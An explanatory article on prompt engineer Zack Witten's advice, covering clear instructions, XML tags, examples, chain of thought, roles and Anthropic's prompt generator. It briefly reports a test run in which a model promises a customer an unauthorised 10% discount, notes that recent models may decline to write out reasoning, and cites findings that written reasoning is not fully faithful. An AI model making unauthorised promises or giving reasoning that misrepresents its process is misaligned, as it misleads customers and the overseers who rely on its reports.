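# Zack Witten on prompting: clear communication over tricks

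## Zack Witten's work on prompting and the basic terms

Zack Witten is a prompt engineer who became known for his work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. A language model is a program that produces text in response to text, and a prompt is the text someone gives it. Prompt engineers write prompts, run them, read the responses and revise the prompts. This work matters most to businesses that build products on a model, because the same prompt has to work with input its author will never see.

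Kennedy reports in *27 Prompt Engineering Tips from Expert Prompt Engineers at Anthropic* that Witten first helped individual customers with their prompts and later turned to prompt generation and teaching materials. AI Engineer's unsigned conference profile, *Zack Witten*, also describes his move from customer work to tools. Before that, according to the profile, he worked with his brother Jacob on GRAMPA, a dataset of antimicrobial peptides (short protein chains that can stop bacteria from growing), and used neural networks to predict which sequences would be effective. He also publicly probed chatbots for odd behaviour as a sideline.

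His current job is harder to establish. PromptLayer's *Prompt Engineering with Anthropic Claude* (2024), a software vendor's blog post, called him a senior prompt engineer in July 2024. The latest evidence that he was at the company dates from January 2026 and comes from Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. The acknowledgements in the EPUB edition thank him among the people "at Anthropic" who gave feedback, but don't give his job title. Anthropic's PDF of the same text has the same list without his name, and neither edition explains the difference.

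Witten mainly argues that a good prompt communicates clearly, telling the model what a capable person new to the job would need to know. Well-chosen examples, having the model reason before it answers, and testing the prompt on real input all help. Tricks are wordings that are supposed to improve the output without telling the model anything more about the task, and they matter less as models get better.

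### Where his advice comes from

Most of what Witten has taught in public comes from two recordings made in 2024. The better one, *Building with Anthropic's Claude* (Neuwirth and Witten, 2024), is a 95-minute workshop from that June at the AI Engineer World's Fair, a conference for software developers. Jamie Neuwirth, Anthropic's head of startup sales, spoke for the first three minutes. Then Witten, the "prompt doctor", repaired prompts that members of the audience had posted to a Slack channel. He read each prompt aloud and ran it in the Console, Anthropic's web tool for writing and trying out prompts. Then he asked its owner what was wrong with the result, changed the wording and ran it again.

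The full transcript survives, which makes it the best evidence of what Witten thought. It has no speaker labels, so readers have to tell him from his audience by context. This is usually easy because he is the one typing, but some lines take more care. When someone asked how far to go with XML tags, the paired labels that mark off the parts of a prompt, Witten began to answer. In the next line, the speaker says that XML "isn't even that important" and that the main thing is to separate the parts clearly. That speaker is almost certainly Witten, because the line continues his unfinished sentence and he makes a similar point a moment later. The transcript also doesn't show what was on the screen, so when Witten says "we can go like this", the edit itself is missing.

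Witten demonstrated his prompt repairs, most of them on one or a few inputs, with models that were new that summer (Claude 3.5 Sonnet had just come out). The demonstrations show his method well but prove little about how general any rule is. Witten acknowledged this when he advised putting information above instructions, because Anthropic had found that Claude follows instructions more closely when they are near the end of a prompt. He told the audience to test that themselves, and called the warning "a blanket statement that applies to everything that I said".

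The other recording is a roundtable from September 2024, which Fortune (2025) described as an hour-long conversation on YouTube. Witten spoke with Amanda Askell, who led a team on alignment fine-tuning (further training that shapes how a model behaves), Alex Albert, who led developer relations, and David Hershey, who helped customers use Claude. No transcript that names the speakers is easily available, so attributing remarks to them depends on write-ups by people who watched the video. Kennedy's is the most useful because it names the speakers for many of its 27 tips and includes some of their disagreements. It is still a viewer's paraphrase and has flaws. For example, Kennedy refers to three prompt engineers in the opening line but names four in the introduction.

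A direct quotation is no more reliable. The Decoder's *Anthropic experts share top tips for effective AI prompting* quotes Witten as saying that talking to a model is "very similar to talking to a person", in sentences much smoother than anything in the workshop transcript. The idea is consistent with everything else he is on record as saying, but the wording may be the outlet's.

Witten has also given a talk on a podcast from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and he posts on X as @zswitten. The two recordings date from the period of Claude 3 and Claude 3.5, several generations of models ago, so they cannot show whether he has since changed his mind. Anthropic's prompting guides overlap heavily with his advice, but they list no authors, so they are evidence of what the company recommends rather than of his current views.

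### The basic terms in one prompt

A short prompt for an imaginary lamp shop is enough to show most of the vocabulary:

```
<document>
{{LETTER}}
</document>

The letter above is from a customer. In one sentence, tell the clerk who will answer it what the customer wants. Put the sentence in <request> tags.

<example>
Letter: "I ordered two lamps on 3 May and only one came.
Please send the other."
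<request>The customer wants the missing second lamp from an
order of 3 May.</request>
</example>
```

As printed, this is a **prompt template**, a reusable prompt with blanks that take new input each time. Witten calls the blanks variables. The only variable here is LETTER, marked by the double braces that the Console uses. Once a real letter replaces it, the template becomes a **prompt**. Anthropic gives several reasons for using templates in its documentation. The most practical is that a developer can try many inputs by changing only the variable, and can keep track of revisions to the fixed part.

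The labels in angle brackets are **XML tags**. Each pair marks where one part of the prompt begins and ends, so the model is less likely to mistake a sentence in the customer's letter for an instruction. At the workshop, someone asked Witten why he used XML and not Markdown, another common way of marking up text. He answered that Claude was trained on a lot of XML, so it "works a little bit better". A program can also use the request tags to extract the sentence from the reply.

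The letter about the lamps, with its answer, is a **few-shot example**, a sample input and a good output placed in the prompt to show what the user wants. A real prompt would often have several. Witten also calls them multi-shot examples, and *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic's current guide, uses both names. Multi-turn refers to a conversation with several exchanges. Witten mixed up multi-shot and multi-turn at the workshop and corrected himself.

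The lamp shop could add a **system prompt**, a separate opening message that sets the model's role or standing instructions. One sentence might be enough, saying that the model sorts mail for the shop's returns desk. For difficult letters, the shop might want **chain of thought**, reasoning that the model writes out before its final answer. The shop could ask for this by adding a line to the template that tells the model to list every complaint in the letter before it writes the request.

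A **prefill** is the opening of the model's reply, written by the user, which the model then continues. If the shop's program supplied the opening request tag, Claude would go straight to the sentence itself and skip any introduction such as "Here is the summary". Witten described this as putting words in Claude's mouth, and it was one of his favourite tools in 2024. Anthropic has since withdrawn it, starting with the Claude 4.6 models, which return an error if a request ends in a prefill. Anthropic instead recommends plain instructions or a feature that forces replies into a fixed format.

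A **test case** is a sample input for checking whether a prompt produces acceptable output. Good ones for the lamp shop would include a letter that asks for two things and a letter that asks for nothing. The workshop's first prompt was for a chatbot that talks to patients about a medication review. Witten typed the owner's sample questions into the Console's Evaluate tab, including "who are you?" and whether the patient could come tomorrow instead. He then ran the same questions on the revised prompt.

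### The prompt generator

A newcomer writing a template like the one above starts with a blank page, so Anthropic had Claude write the first draft. Anthropic's *Metaprompt* (2024), a notebook of ready-to-run code released on 18 March 2024, contains one very long prompt that Claude uses to write another prompt. On 20 May, Anthropic added the same feature to its Console as the prompt generator, which it announced in *Generate better prompts in the developer console* (2024).

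The user describes the task, which can be as short as "Draft an email responding to a customer complaint", and may also name the variables. The user then gets back a prompt template they can edit.

In between, Claude reads the metaprompt, which begins by telling it to write instructions for "an eager, helpful, but inexperienced and unworldly AI assistant". This is close to Witten's own picture of the reader. Five worked pairs of task and template follow as few-shot examples. The shortest checks whether two sentences mean the same thing, and a much longer one sets up a maths tutor with sample lessons. Claude then has to list the variables and plan where each will go before writing the instructions.

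The notebook contains a prefill. If the user has named the variables, the code writes them into the start of Claude's reply, so Claude treats them as settled and goes straight to the plan. The published code calls Claude Sonnet 4.5, which still accepts prefills. Because of the prefill, the code would need changing to run on Claude 4.6 or later.

Several habits that Witten teaches are written into the metaprompt as rules:

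- Long inputs come before the directions on what to do with them.
- XML tags go around each variable, so that Claude can see where it starts and ends.
- If the task calls for a score and a justification, the justification comes first.
- Complicated tasks get a space for reasoning before the answer, and simple tasks do without.

The finished templates often open by giving Claude a role, such as content moderator, and sometimes include examples that Claude made up. They don't always follow the tagging rule strictly. In the announcement, Anthropic showed a template for translating code into Python that puts tags around the code but not around the name of the programming language, which appears within a sentence.

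Anthropic wrote that generated prompts often do better than those beginners write by hand, but published no figures with the claim. The announcement quotes a data scientist at ZoomInfo, a customer, who credited the tool with cutting the time spent refining prompts by 80%, though this is one customer's estimate in a piece of marketing. Anthropic is more modest in the notebook. It says the metaprompt is for single questions and answers, not longer conversations, and that its output is a starting point users should feel free to change. Anthropic's guide from the Claude 3 period, *Prompt engineering*, called the tool experimental and suggested it for writing first drafts or producing many variations to test.

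The notebook's sample run shows why a draft needs to be tested, not just read. Claude wrote a sensible-looking template for answering a customer complaint, with advice on tone, a good and a bad sample reply, and a rule against unauthorised promises. The notebook then runs the template on a test complaint, using a smaller Claude model. In its reply, the model promises a discount on the next purchase, with "10%" in brackets, although nothing in the template authorises one.

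It is hard to tell how much Witten contributed to the prompt generator. Kennedy says he was working on prompt generation by the time of the roundtable, and AI Engineer lists a prompt generator among the tools that came out of his customer work. Anthropic published both the notebook and the announcement under the company's name alone. These sources support crediting him with work on the generator, but not with writing its text. The text has a few typing errors and repeats one of its notes word for word. That is a little surprising given Witten's remark at the workshop that he is "pretty obsessive" about fixing such things, but it doesn't settle whether he wrote the text.

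### Getting a model to help

Witten told the workshop that he used Claude a lot to write prompts, and that he often wrote them in a code editor with an AI completion tool, mainly to avoid typing the closing tags when tags were nested. When an audience member asked why he didn't let Claude fix the capital letters in a prompt, Witten thought it would probably work, but he was not fully confident that Claude would copy everything else word for word. He would rather have Claude write code to capitalise the first word of each sentence, though he worried about how the code would handle an ellipsis.

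By Kennedy's account, both he and Askell recommended at the roundtable getting a model's help with prompts, because training data now includes material about prompting and models therefore have some idea of what a good prompt looks like. Askell gives the model her draft and tells it not to do the task, only to tell her what is unclear or what it doesn't understand. She then fixes the draft herself.

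Her method seems to fit Witten's central claim better. If prompts mostly fail because the writer left something out, a generator can only guess at what is missing, and the guess will look as finished as the rest of the template. Asking a question lets the person who knows the answer supply it. The generator depends on that person too, because Anthropic advised users to describe the task and the output they wanted in detail, which is most of the work of writing the prompt.

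## Writing instructions for a capable reader who lacks context

Witten's advice on instructions rests on an argument he never set out in steps. A good model can do most of the tasks people bring to it. It has broad general knowledge, but its only information about a particular job is what the prompt contains. So when a response is bad, the most likely cause is that the writer left out a fact or standard they know. The writer can fix the prompt by finding what is missing and adding it.

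Kennedy reports that all four speakers at the roundtable made some version of this point. When customers ask Hershey for help with a prompt, he has them describe what they want the model to do, then tells them to write that down, because that is their prompt. The hard part is noticing what they haven't mentioned. Fortune quotes Hershey as calling it "immensely challenging" to strip away one's own assumptions.

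Before the roundtable, Karina Nguyen of Anthropic was already telling people to explain a request to Claude as carefully as they would to another person (AI Engineer, 2023). Any extra words had to clarify the task.

*6 Techniques for Effective Prompt Engineering* (Dakan and Feller, 2025), a handout for an Anthropic course, shows how much a short request can leave out. Its "before" prompt asks for a personal art portfolio website. The "after" prompt lists six sections, a menu that stays in view and collapses on phones, a sunset colour palette and a switch between dark and light. A model could build a competent site from either prompt, but only the longer one describes the site this person wanted. Missing context can also cause factual errors. In Anthropic's *Prompting 101*, a talk that builds one prompt in stages, Claude mistakes a car accident for a skiing accident until the presenters tell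 it that cars are involved.

Witten compared prompting with talking to a person and with teaching. The teaching comparison adds advice on what to do after a mistake. As Kennedy describes it, a good teacher tries to understand the thinking that led to the mistake, then explains the material in a way that suits the student better. A prompt writer can likewise use a bad answer to work out how the model understood the instruction, then reword it instead of repeating it more firmly.

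### The medication-review agent

At the workshop, Witten fixed the medication-review chatbot first. In the transcript of Neuwirth and Witten, the prompt's owner, Gordie, says the chatbot's answer to "who are you?" was "way too long" and that he wanted no more than one sentence.

Witten first put tags around the background information, the instructions and the patient's message, and numbered an unnumbered rule. When he reran the test questions, the answers were still too long. The changes made the prompt tidier but added no information about length.

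The prompt already had a rule, number seven, to be concise and offer only relevant information. Witten explained that "concise" might mean one word in some settings, but a concise book review might fill a page. Claude had to guess which sense Gordie meant. An audience member suggested that a long prompt also encourages long answers. Witten thought Claude might pick up on such clues if the prompt doesn't mention length, but he didn't accept this as a general rule.

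Witten then asked for two to four sentences. He chose a range because "exactly three" might be too constraining, though he said he was only guessing. The answers still looked too long, so he changed the limit to one or two sentences and never more than three. Claude then gave two answers of two sentences and one of three. People in the room agreed that this was better, and Claude had varied the length to suit the question without further instructions. But none of the answers met Gordie's original limit of one sentence, which Witten never put into the prompt.

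When asked about coming in tomorrow instead, Claude apologised and said it had no information about scheduling. Witten asked whether that was true, and Gordie told him the service was available 24 hours a day. Claude still gave much the same answer after the revisions. Gordie first said that the right reply was "Sure, what time tomorrow?", then explained that he had left out the opening hours on purpose to see what the model would do. Given that test, Claude was right to admit that it didn't know, and Witten left the prompt as it was. If Gordie had wanted the chatbot to offer an appointment, he would have needed to add the hours, because otherwise Claude could only have made them up.

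A prompt for grading Japanese translations had a smaller gap. It used a one-to-five scale, and Witten asked which end was best. The grade descriptions implied that five was best, but he thought the prompt should probably state it anyway.

"Engaging" is harder to define than "concise". When the owner of a tweet-writing prompt found the results "adequate, but not engaging", Witten told Claude to make them engaging, which helped only a little. He said further improvement would take examples.

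Checking for missing information is a good first step in fixing a prompt, but other failures at the workshop had different causes. One man wanted Claude to read handwritten labels in a photograph, and it often misread the number 8687. Witten suggested cropping and enlarging the image, and having Claude describe everything in it first. But he could hardly read the writing himself, and he doubted that any wording would help. Another developer's prompt demanded several times that the model return only JSON, a format for structured data, because the Claude 3 models he had used didn't always follow that instruction.

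### Order, separation and plain words

Witten thought separating the parts of a prompt mattered more than the choice of labels. The separation matters most when the prompt contains someone else's words. An audience member had found that Claude hallucinated more when background material went in the user's message, apparently because Claude mistook it for something the user had said. That person's team had moved more of the material to the system prompt. By default, Witten kept everything in the user's message and clearly labeled the user's words, but he had heard the complaint often enough to say he was "unusually likely to be wrong" about this.

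His rule of putting instructions below the information applied particularly to prompts with long documents. He moved the instructions down in both the tweet prompt and a prompt for summarising text.

He followed the usual advice on English style. Short sentences and small words are generally better, but a big word is fine if the writer is sure it's exactly right. He sometimes used more academic language on purpose to make the output sound more academic. A prompt's style can affect the style of the response even if the writer doesn't intend it to.

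For output in another language, Witten recommended writing the prompt in that language, but only if the writer speaks it. Someone who knows only English should write a good English prompt rather than a worse one in a language they can't read. Ideally, they would explain the task to a native speaker, who would write the prompt.

### Saying what not to do

Witten thought positive instructions worked slightly better than negative ones. If a prompt has to rule something out, he advised doing so once and lightly. Repeatedly telling a model not to talk about elephants might make it more likely to mention one. He compared this with raising children, where a parent who says there are no prunes today and changes the subject will get less resistance than one who keeps bringing up the prunes.

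This came up while he was fixing a prompt that a design firm used for interviews with imaginary customers. The user could switch between characters, and when Witten asked one of them, Sam, how he found the best prices for medication, Claude began its reply with "as Sam", which a real person wouldn't say in the middle of an interview.

Witten first told Claude to put the character's name in brackets before each reply. He also restarted the conversation, because Claude might copy its earlier mistake if it could still see it. The new answer didn't include the phrase "as Sam", but it still referred to the character in a similarly stiff way. Then he added that Claude didn't need to say too much about its persona and should "just stay in character". The next answer was much better.

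When someone asked about the negative wording, Witten admitted he had no good reason for it. He had combined a mild negative with a positive instruction, so the result doesn't show which one helped. The elephant warning is plausible, but no one tested it in the workshop.

### Whether to give the model a role

Askell and Witten disagreed at the roundtable about telling a model to be someone else. By Kennedy's account, Askell advises against prompts such as "Pretend you are a teacher grading a quiz". She would tell the model that she needs help grading a quiz and describe the job. She argued that models increasingly understand how people use them, and that a writer who describes a different task can't expect the model to do the real one well. Hershey also favoured describing the actual situation, for example that the model is a support chatbot in a pop-up window on a company's website.

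Witten defended roles with the example of grading charts. Telling the model to grade them like a high school teacher suggests how strict to be and what to overlook in a beginner's work, which would otherwise take a paragraph to explain.

The two positions are closer than they sound. Askell objects mainly to false statements about the model, such as "You are a teacher", whereas "grade this like a teacher" can accurately describe what the user wants. But Witten's own practice went further than his defence. At the workshop, he said a role was the only thing he ever put in a system prompt. For the tweets, he told Claude it was an AI influencer and introduced the sample tweets as ones "you wrote", although a person might have written them.

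Anthropic's teaching materials also cover giving the AI a role. Dakan and Feller list it among their six techniques, and Anthropic recommends it in its documentation on system prompts. In the documentation's example, a plain request for an analysis of quarterly results gets a tidy summary that recommends staying on the current course. A second prompt gives Claude the role of chief financial officer at a fast-growing software company. But it also includes the detail that the analysis is for a board meeting, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of any difference comes from the role.

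In *Playing Pretend*, Basil and colleagues (2025) separated the two more clearly. They gave six models difficult multiple-choice questions in subjects such as science and law, with and without a role. Telling a model that it was an expert in the subject made no significant difference, except for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Telling it that it was a layperson, a young child or a toddler generally lowered its score. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 27 tasks and found slightly better results for expert roles, which usually helped or made no significant difference. But irrelevant details about the character could reduce performance by almost 30 percentage points.

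These results are evidence against using "you are an expert" to get more accurate answers. A physics question already shows that the task is physics, so the role adds nothing. The results don't refute Witten's use of the teacher, because a chart has no single correct grade and the comparison gives the model information about the standard. The toddler result even fits his view, since it suggests that models do act on what a role implies. BriefRead's *AI prompt engineering*, a summary of the roundtable, sensibly says that a role can help but shouldn't be a substitute for giving the details.

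### Whether grammar matters

Askell leaves typos in her prompts and often skips capital letters and punctuation, but Witten fixes all of these in his. At the workshop, he said he had seen better grammar help in a few cases and had read some quantitative work showing that typos hurt performance. He added that nobody knew for sure and that he was partly just obsessive. When he set out to fix Gordie's prompt roughly in order of importance, he left the capital letters for later.

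In Kennedy's account of the roundtable, he gave a different reason. Perfect grammar might not directly improve the responses, but a writer who rereads a prompt closely enough to catch typos will also catch more serious problems. If so, clean prompts could perform better on average even if typos themselves do no harm.

Typos can make a model less accurate. In *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, Gan and colleagues (2024) used a program to find the most damaging typos in school maths problems. Changing one character reduced the accuracy of Mistral 7B, a small model, from 43.7% to 38.6%, and changing eight reduced it to 19.2%. Accidental typos should do less damage than ones chosen for their effect, and today's models are much stronger.

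A later study, *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina et al., 2025), is closer to Gordie's chatbot. It altered patients' messages without changing the medical facts, for example by adding typos or extra spaces. Across these changes, the models became more likely to advise patients to look after themselves at home. The prompt writer could not remove these errors by proofreading, because they were in the patients' messages.

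Neither study tested Askell's habit of skipping capitals in instructions to a recent Claude model, so the evidence doesn't settle whether Askell or Witten is right. But fixing errors takes very little effort, so Witten's habit is safer for a prompt that a business will run thousands of times.

### Where the comparison with a person fails

Anthropic's current guide, *Prompting best practices*, tells users to think of Claude as a brilliant new employee who doesn't know their norms and workflows. An older Anthropic post, *Prompt engineering for business performance*, compared Claude to an intern on the first day of the job, much like the inexperienced assistant in the metaprompt. The imagined reader has become more skilled but still knows nothing about the user's particular job. This suggests spending fewer words on how to do the work and more on the situation. Askell similarly imagined her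 reader as an educated layperson, to whom she explains difficult ideas without talking down.

A new employee, however, can ask questions. According to BriefRead's summary, models may not ask for clarification as people do. Claude guessed what Gordie meant by "concise" instead of asking him. An employee also remembers last week's explanation, but a prompt template has to include everything the model needs each time. Some of Witten's rules, such as his preference for XML tags, depend on how Anthropic trained Claude and don't come from the comparison with an employee.

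A deeper objection is that there is no person to talk to. Schmidt (2023) argued in *You've never talked to a language model* that a chatbot such as ChatGPT is a fictional character, no more real than Hamlet, whose lines the model writes. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) starts from a similar idea but supports Witten's advice much more. Marks and colleagues propose that a model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that further training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Because users are in effect dealing with that character, they recommend reasoning about its psychology in human terms. If they are right, writing prompts as if to a person can work even if the model isn't one.

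Witten himself pointed out one difference, that a conversation with a model can be restarted. By Kennedy's account, he advised people who are getting nowhere to start over with a rewritten opening prompt. Starting over helps because a model can keep following its own mistakes. The man with the handwritten labels had noticed that when Claude misread the first one, it tended to repeat the misreading on the others. Witten agreed and explained that the model strongly tends to stay consistent with what it has already written.

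## Examples, and reasoning before the answer

Some requirements are hard to put into words. Charlie, who brought the tweet-writing prompt to the workshop, wanted five to ten tweets about a long article, with no hashtags, no hyperbole and nothing "cringe". The transcript of Neuwirth and Witten shows that the first tweets obeyed the rules anyone could check. When later asked to be engaging, the model mostly added questions and exclamation marks. Witten also raised the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, but could hardly tell the results apart.

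An audience member said that "engaging" was too general and subjective, and Witten agreed. Gordie could replace "concise" with a number of sentences, but could not use a number to describe what Charlie found cringe. People can recognise a cringe tweet more easily than they can define one, so they can give Claude examples instead of a definition.

Witten would start with one document and have Claude write a batch of tweets about it, perhaps a hundred. He would keep the best, perhaps seven, correct any that were nearly right, and write a few more himself or ask a friend to. He would then put the document and its approved tweets into the prompt as an example. Claude would write tweets about a second document, Witten would choose again, and he would keep adding examples to the prompt this way, one document at a time. He described this process without running it, and the numbers were only illustrations.

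In this procedure, Claude drafts the tweets and a person judges them. If the person only selects, even the best seven will be tweets Claude was likely to write anyway. Someone who wants a voice that Claude rarely produces will have to do more of the editing and writing themselves.

Witten admitted that he had spent too little time on examples, given how important they are. He said that most of the gains from writing a good prompt came from picking the right document and tweets and adjusting their tone, and that in some ways this mattered more than "everything else that I've said combined". He thought the JSON prompt might be an exception, because prefills and tags already worked so well there.

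### Choosing the examples

Witten said he also used bad examples, though not in every prompt. He especially liked to use them in contrasting pairs, such as a cringe tweet and an excellent tweet about the same document. In his experience, bad examples alone don't usually get the desired result. The pairing makes sense because both tweets have the same subject, so the main difference for Claude to notice is the tone.

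Another questioner had very long documents and wanted to save money, since the model has to read every example each time the prompt runs. He asked whether to use one complete example or shortened versions of several. Witten preferred one extremely good example. He didn't mention it, but shortening a document can also remove a fact that appears in the tweets, and the example then shows Claude a writer who makes things up.

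Witten warned that Claude might pick up details from a single example and carry them over to the next document. If the sample tweets all mention a price, for instance, Claude may look for a price in an article that has none. He advised checking the outputs for this. Anthropic's current guide recommends examples that cover unusual cases and vary enough to prevent such accidental patterns, which one example can't do. It is therefore sensible to start with one good pair and add a second if Claude copies details from the first.

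Witten was less sure about how to lay out the examples. He normally put them all in one block, mainly because this was less work than presenting them as earlier exchanges between a user and the model. He had once compared the two layouts on a few datasets and found little difference, but he didn't have much confidence in the test.

### Why the reasoning comes first

Witten's examples could also show Claude how to prepare. In the tweet prompt, he added a list of key points between the sample document and its tweets, and told Claude to produce the same kind of list before writing new tweets. He called this a lightweight chain of thought.

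His reason for the order comes from how a language model works. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes a forward pass, which is one run through the model's network. A model that answers with only a grade must choose it in the pass that produces its first token. If it writes an analysis first, each token of the analysis adds another pass, and later passes can use what the model has already written.

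Anthropic's *Let Claude think*, an early guide to the technique, gives the example of asking whether the directors of *Jaws* and *Casino Royale* come from the same country. Claude writes that Steven Spielberg directed *Jaws* and was born in Ohio, then that Martin Campbell directed *Casino Royale* and was born in New Zealand. With both birthplaces written down, it only has to compare the countries. The guide warned that Claude couldn't think privately and return only the answer, because at that time it did its thinking in the steps it wrote out.

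An explanation that comes after the answer can't improve it. An audience member asked whether Witten trusted a model's account of what it had been thinking when it wrote a tweet. He said he didn't trust such reasoning much, especially when it came afterwards. He added that people, too, are good at inventing reasons for what they did and often don't know the real ones. But he would expect a better response if the model had considered its options before writing.

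The same mechanism can make a response worse, because later passes draw on false statements as readily as true ones. The man with the handwritten labels raised this objection after having Claude read them one by one. Witten accepted it, and said it was why self-correction was such an important research problem. Reading each label in a separate request would stop the error from spreading, but the man would then need another request for Claude to compare the labels, which he wanted because one contained a typo.

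### Grading translations

Witten combined examples and reasoning in his advice on the Japanese translation grader. The prompt's owner tested it on a translation he called terrible and wanted scored one out of five, but Claude gave it a three. He said Claude noticed errors, and could list a dozen in a single text, but its scores were "all over the place".

The content of the text was fine, and the owner suspected that Claude was grading that instead of the translation. Witten had seen this before. Models tend to praise every aspect of a text on a pleasant subject, including how well it flows, and to find more fault with a text on an unpleasant one. He began adding a line telling Claude to judge the quality of the translation separately from the subject.

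The prompt already asked for an analysis before the score, and Witten approved of that. The failure shows that extra computation isn't enough. Claude could find the errors, but the prompt gave it little guidance on how many errors, or how serious, should earn a translation a score of one. Witten mainly recommended adding at least one example for each score, with an explanation of why the translation deserved it, placed before the score. He also wanted the prompt to say in more detail how the clues should affect the score. Writing all this is tedious, he said, but Claude can produce drafts for a person to edit, and examples improve performance more than almost anything else.

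Witten couldn't write these examples because he doesn't speak Japanese, and he and Neuwirth never reran the prompt with them. *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (2024) gives some reason to think that covering every grade would matter. The paper tested worked examples of reasoning on a classical planning problem. The examples helped when new problems closely resembled them, but the gains quickly disappeared on larger or more general problems that the same procedure could solve. The models were apparently matching patterns more than learning the procedure. If graders behave similarly, an example explaining why one translation earned a five will teach a model little about why another should get a two.

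Witten would use about five grades. He did not object to number scales in themselves, but he doubted that a model choosing a number from 1 to 100 would be well calibrated, meaning that its scores would match real differences in quality.

Another audience member suggested asking the model for the score alone and reading its token probabilities to get a finer score. Before a model writes a token, it assigns a probability to each possible one, and some companies let developers see the logarithms of these probabilities. A model might give a 50% probability to "two" and 40% to "three", which gives more information than a score of two.

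Witten thought this would lose more than it gained, because the model would no longer write its analysis. He expected a plain grade after an analysis to be more accurate than detailed probabilities without an analysis. A developer could in principle have both by letting the model write the analysis, stopping it before the grade, sending the analysis back as a prefill and reading the probabilities of the next token. But Witten couldn't name a model that offered both prefills and probabilities.

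He gave no measurements for this comparison, and at least one experiment from the same year had the opposite result. *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024) compared GPT-4's judgements with people's. When the prompt ended with "Let's think step by step", GPT-4 sometimes gave no reasoning, or gave it after the score. A firmer instruction made it write its reasons first, but its agreement with people was still 0.15 lower than when the prompt didn't ask for reasoning.

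This may be because a grader can find the errors in a translation one by one and then weigh them, whereas people's social intuitions may not come from a series of steps. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced the technique, suggested that it helps most when a hard task needs several steps, the model is large, and making the model larger would bring little improvement. The biggest gain in its arithmetic tests came from PaLM 540B, a very large Google model, on multi-step maths problems. Grading translations seems to fit the condition about steps better than judging a robot's behaviour does, but only a test on the owner's translations could confirm that.

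### Quotations before a summary

The last prompt in the workshop was for summarising documents, and the model sometimes made things up. Witten's best remedy was to have the model extract relevant quotations before writing the summary. The quotations serve the same purpose as the key points in the tweet prompt, but because they are the document's own words, a reader can check them much more easily than a general line of reasoning.

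Witten had used a prefill that started the summary immediately, which would have made Claude skip the quotations, so he rewrote the prefill to begin with them. Time ran out before the owner finished downloading a document that had caused the problem, so this fix also went untested.

The metaprompt, Anthropic's prompt for writing prompts, had included the same idea three months earlier. In one of its sample templates, a customer service assistant copies the relevant lines from an FAQ word for word, in a part of the response hidden from the customer, and then answers. Another has the model number its quotations and refer to them by number, or write "No relevant quotes" if it finds none, so that it doesn't have to quote something irrelevant.

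Anthropic still gives this advice for long documents. In the current guide's example, Claude finds quotations in a patient's records and appointment history, then uses them to list information that would help a doctor make a diagnosis. According to the guide, quoting helps Claude concentrate on the relevant passages and ignore the rest. However, a model can still misunderstand a sentence it has copied correctly.

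### Examples with newer models

In July 2026, Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar of the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, cast doubt on the general value of examples. They told Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, that the team had cut the tool's system prompt by 80% for the most advanced models. Shihipar said that earlier models, around Claude Opus 4, had needed a lot of examples, but that removing them had since been "extremely helpful" because Claude was more creative than the examples.

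Willison concluded, in broader terms than Shihipar used, that adding examples to a system prompt is no longer best practice for models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Both men said the finding surprised them, and Willison noted that giving examples had been one of his main tips. Wu added that older models still get the full prompt.

Anthropic's current guide covers even newer models and still calls examples one of the most reliable ways to control the format, tone and structure of a response. The two pieces of advice are compatible because they concern different uses. Claude Code's system prompt has to serve every programmer who uses the tool. Anthropic can't know what the next task will be, so any example it includes will probably differ from that task and may narrow what Claude tries. Charlie's prompt is for one repeated job, and he knows what he wants from it. The translation grader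 is an even clearer case, because its owner wants the same standard applied every time. At the 2024 roundtable, according to The Decoder, the Anthropic team likewise recommended examples especially for business applications.

Shihipar's complaint is also close to Witten's own warning that Claude might fixate on a single example. That fixation matters more now than it did. Copying an example too closely does little harm when a model would have done poorly without help, but a stronger model may have produced something better on its own.

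It's unclear how much the Claude Code examples hurt, because the team also removed prohibitions and other instructions. Willison quotes OpenAI's advice for GPT-5.6 to use leaner system prompts, which raised scores by roughly 10–15% and reduced the number of tokens by 41–66% in a sample of OpenAI's internal tests on coding agents. But the advice covers repeated instructions and tool descriptions as well as examples, so the figures don't show the effect of removing examples alone.

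### Models that reason without being asked

Anthropic's advice on reasoning has changed more than its advice on examples. Its older guide to chain of thought offered three levels. A writer could add "Think step-by-step", list the steps to follow, or list the steps and also have Claude put its reasoning and its answer in separate tags. Its example was a prompt for emails to charity donors. In the more detailed versions, Claude first considers which messages might appeal to a donor with that history of giving, then which parts of the charity's programme might, and then writes the email.

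Newer Claude models have built-in thinking, which means they write out their reasoning in a separate part of the output before they reply. In a guide to an early version of this feature, Anthropic recommended starting with a general request to think deeply and adding specific steps only if the results were poor without them. For a maths problem, it suggested asking Claude to consider several approaches and try another if the first failed, instead of giving it a list of steps that began with identifying the variables. The current guide gives much the same advice, on the grounds that Claude's reasoning is often better than the plan a person would write.

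On the newest models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, thinking is always on. The guide treats requests for a written chain of thought as a fallback for when thinking is off. It also warns that several recent models may decline a prompt to write out their reasoning, which could affect a prompt like the translation grader's, depending on its wording. Requesting a list of translation errors is probably safer than requesting Claude's thoughts, because the owner can use the list, much like the quotations the guide recommends.

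Witten's argument about computation still holds for these models, since they also write their reasoning before the answer, but they no longer need to be told to do so. His explained examples are also still useful. The current guide says that worked examples influence how Claude approaches similar problems in its thinking, and suggests giving the problem, the method and the expected answer. Someone still has to tell a grader that a mistranslated name matters more than an awkward phrase, if that is what the owner believes, because the grader can't reliably work this out by thinking.

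It is less clear whether written reasoning shows how a model reached its answer. Witten claimed only that reasoning in advance improves the response, which can be true even if the reasoning is an incomplete account. In an early guide, Anthropic called Claude's written thoughts invaluable for finding unclear instructions, but in its guide to built-in thinking it cautioned that using them to find faults in Claude's logic is "not always perfectly reliable". David Bau, a computer scientist who studies the inside of neural networks, told the online magazine Persuasion that studies had found the written reasoning isn't totally faithful to what happens inside the network, though it often reveals something useful and is worth checking.

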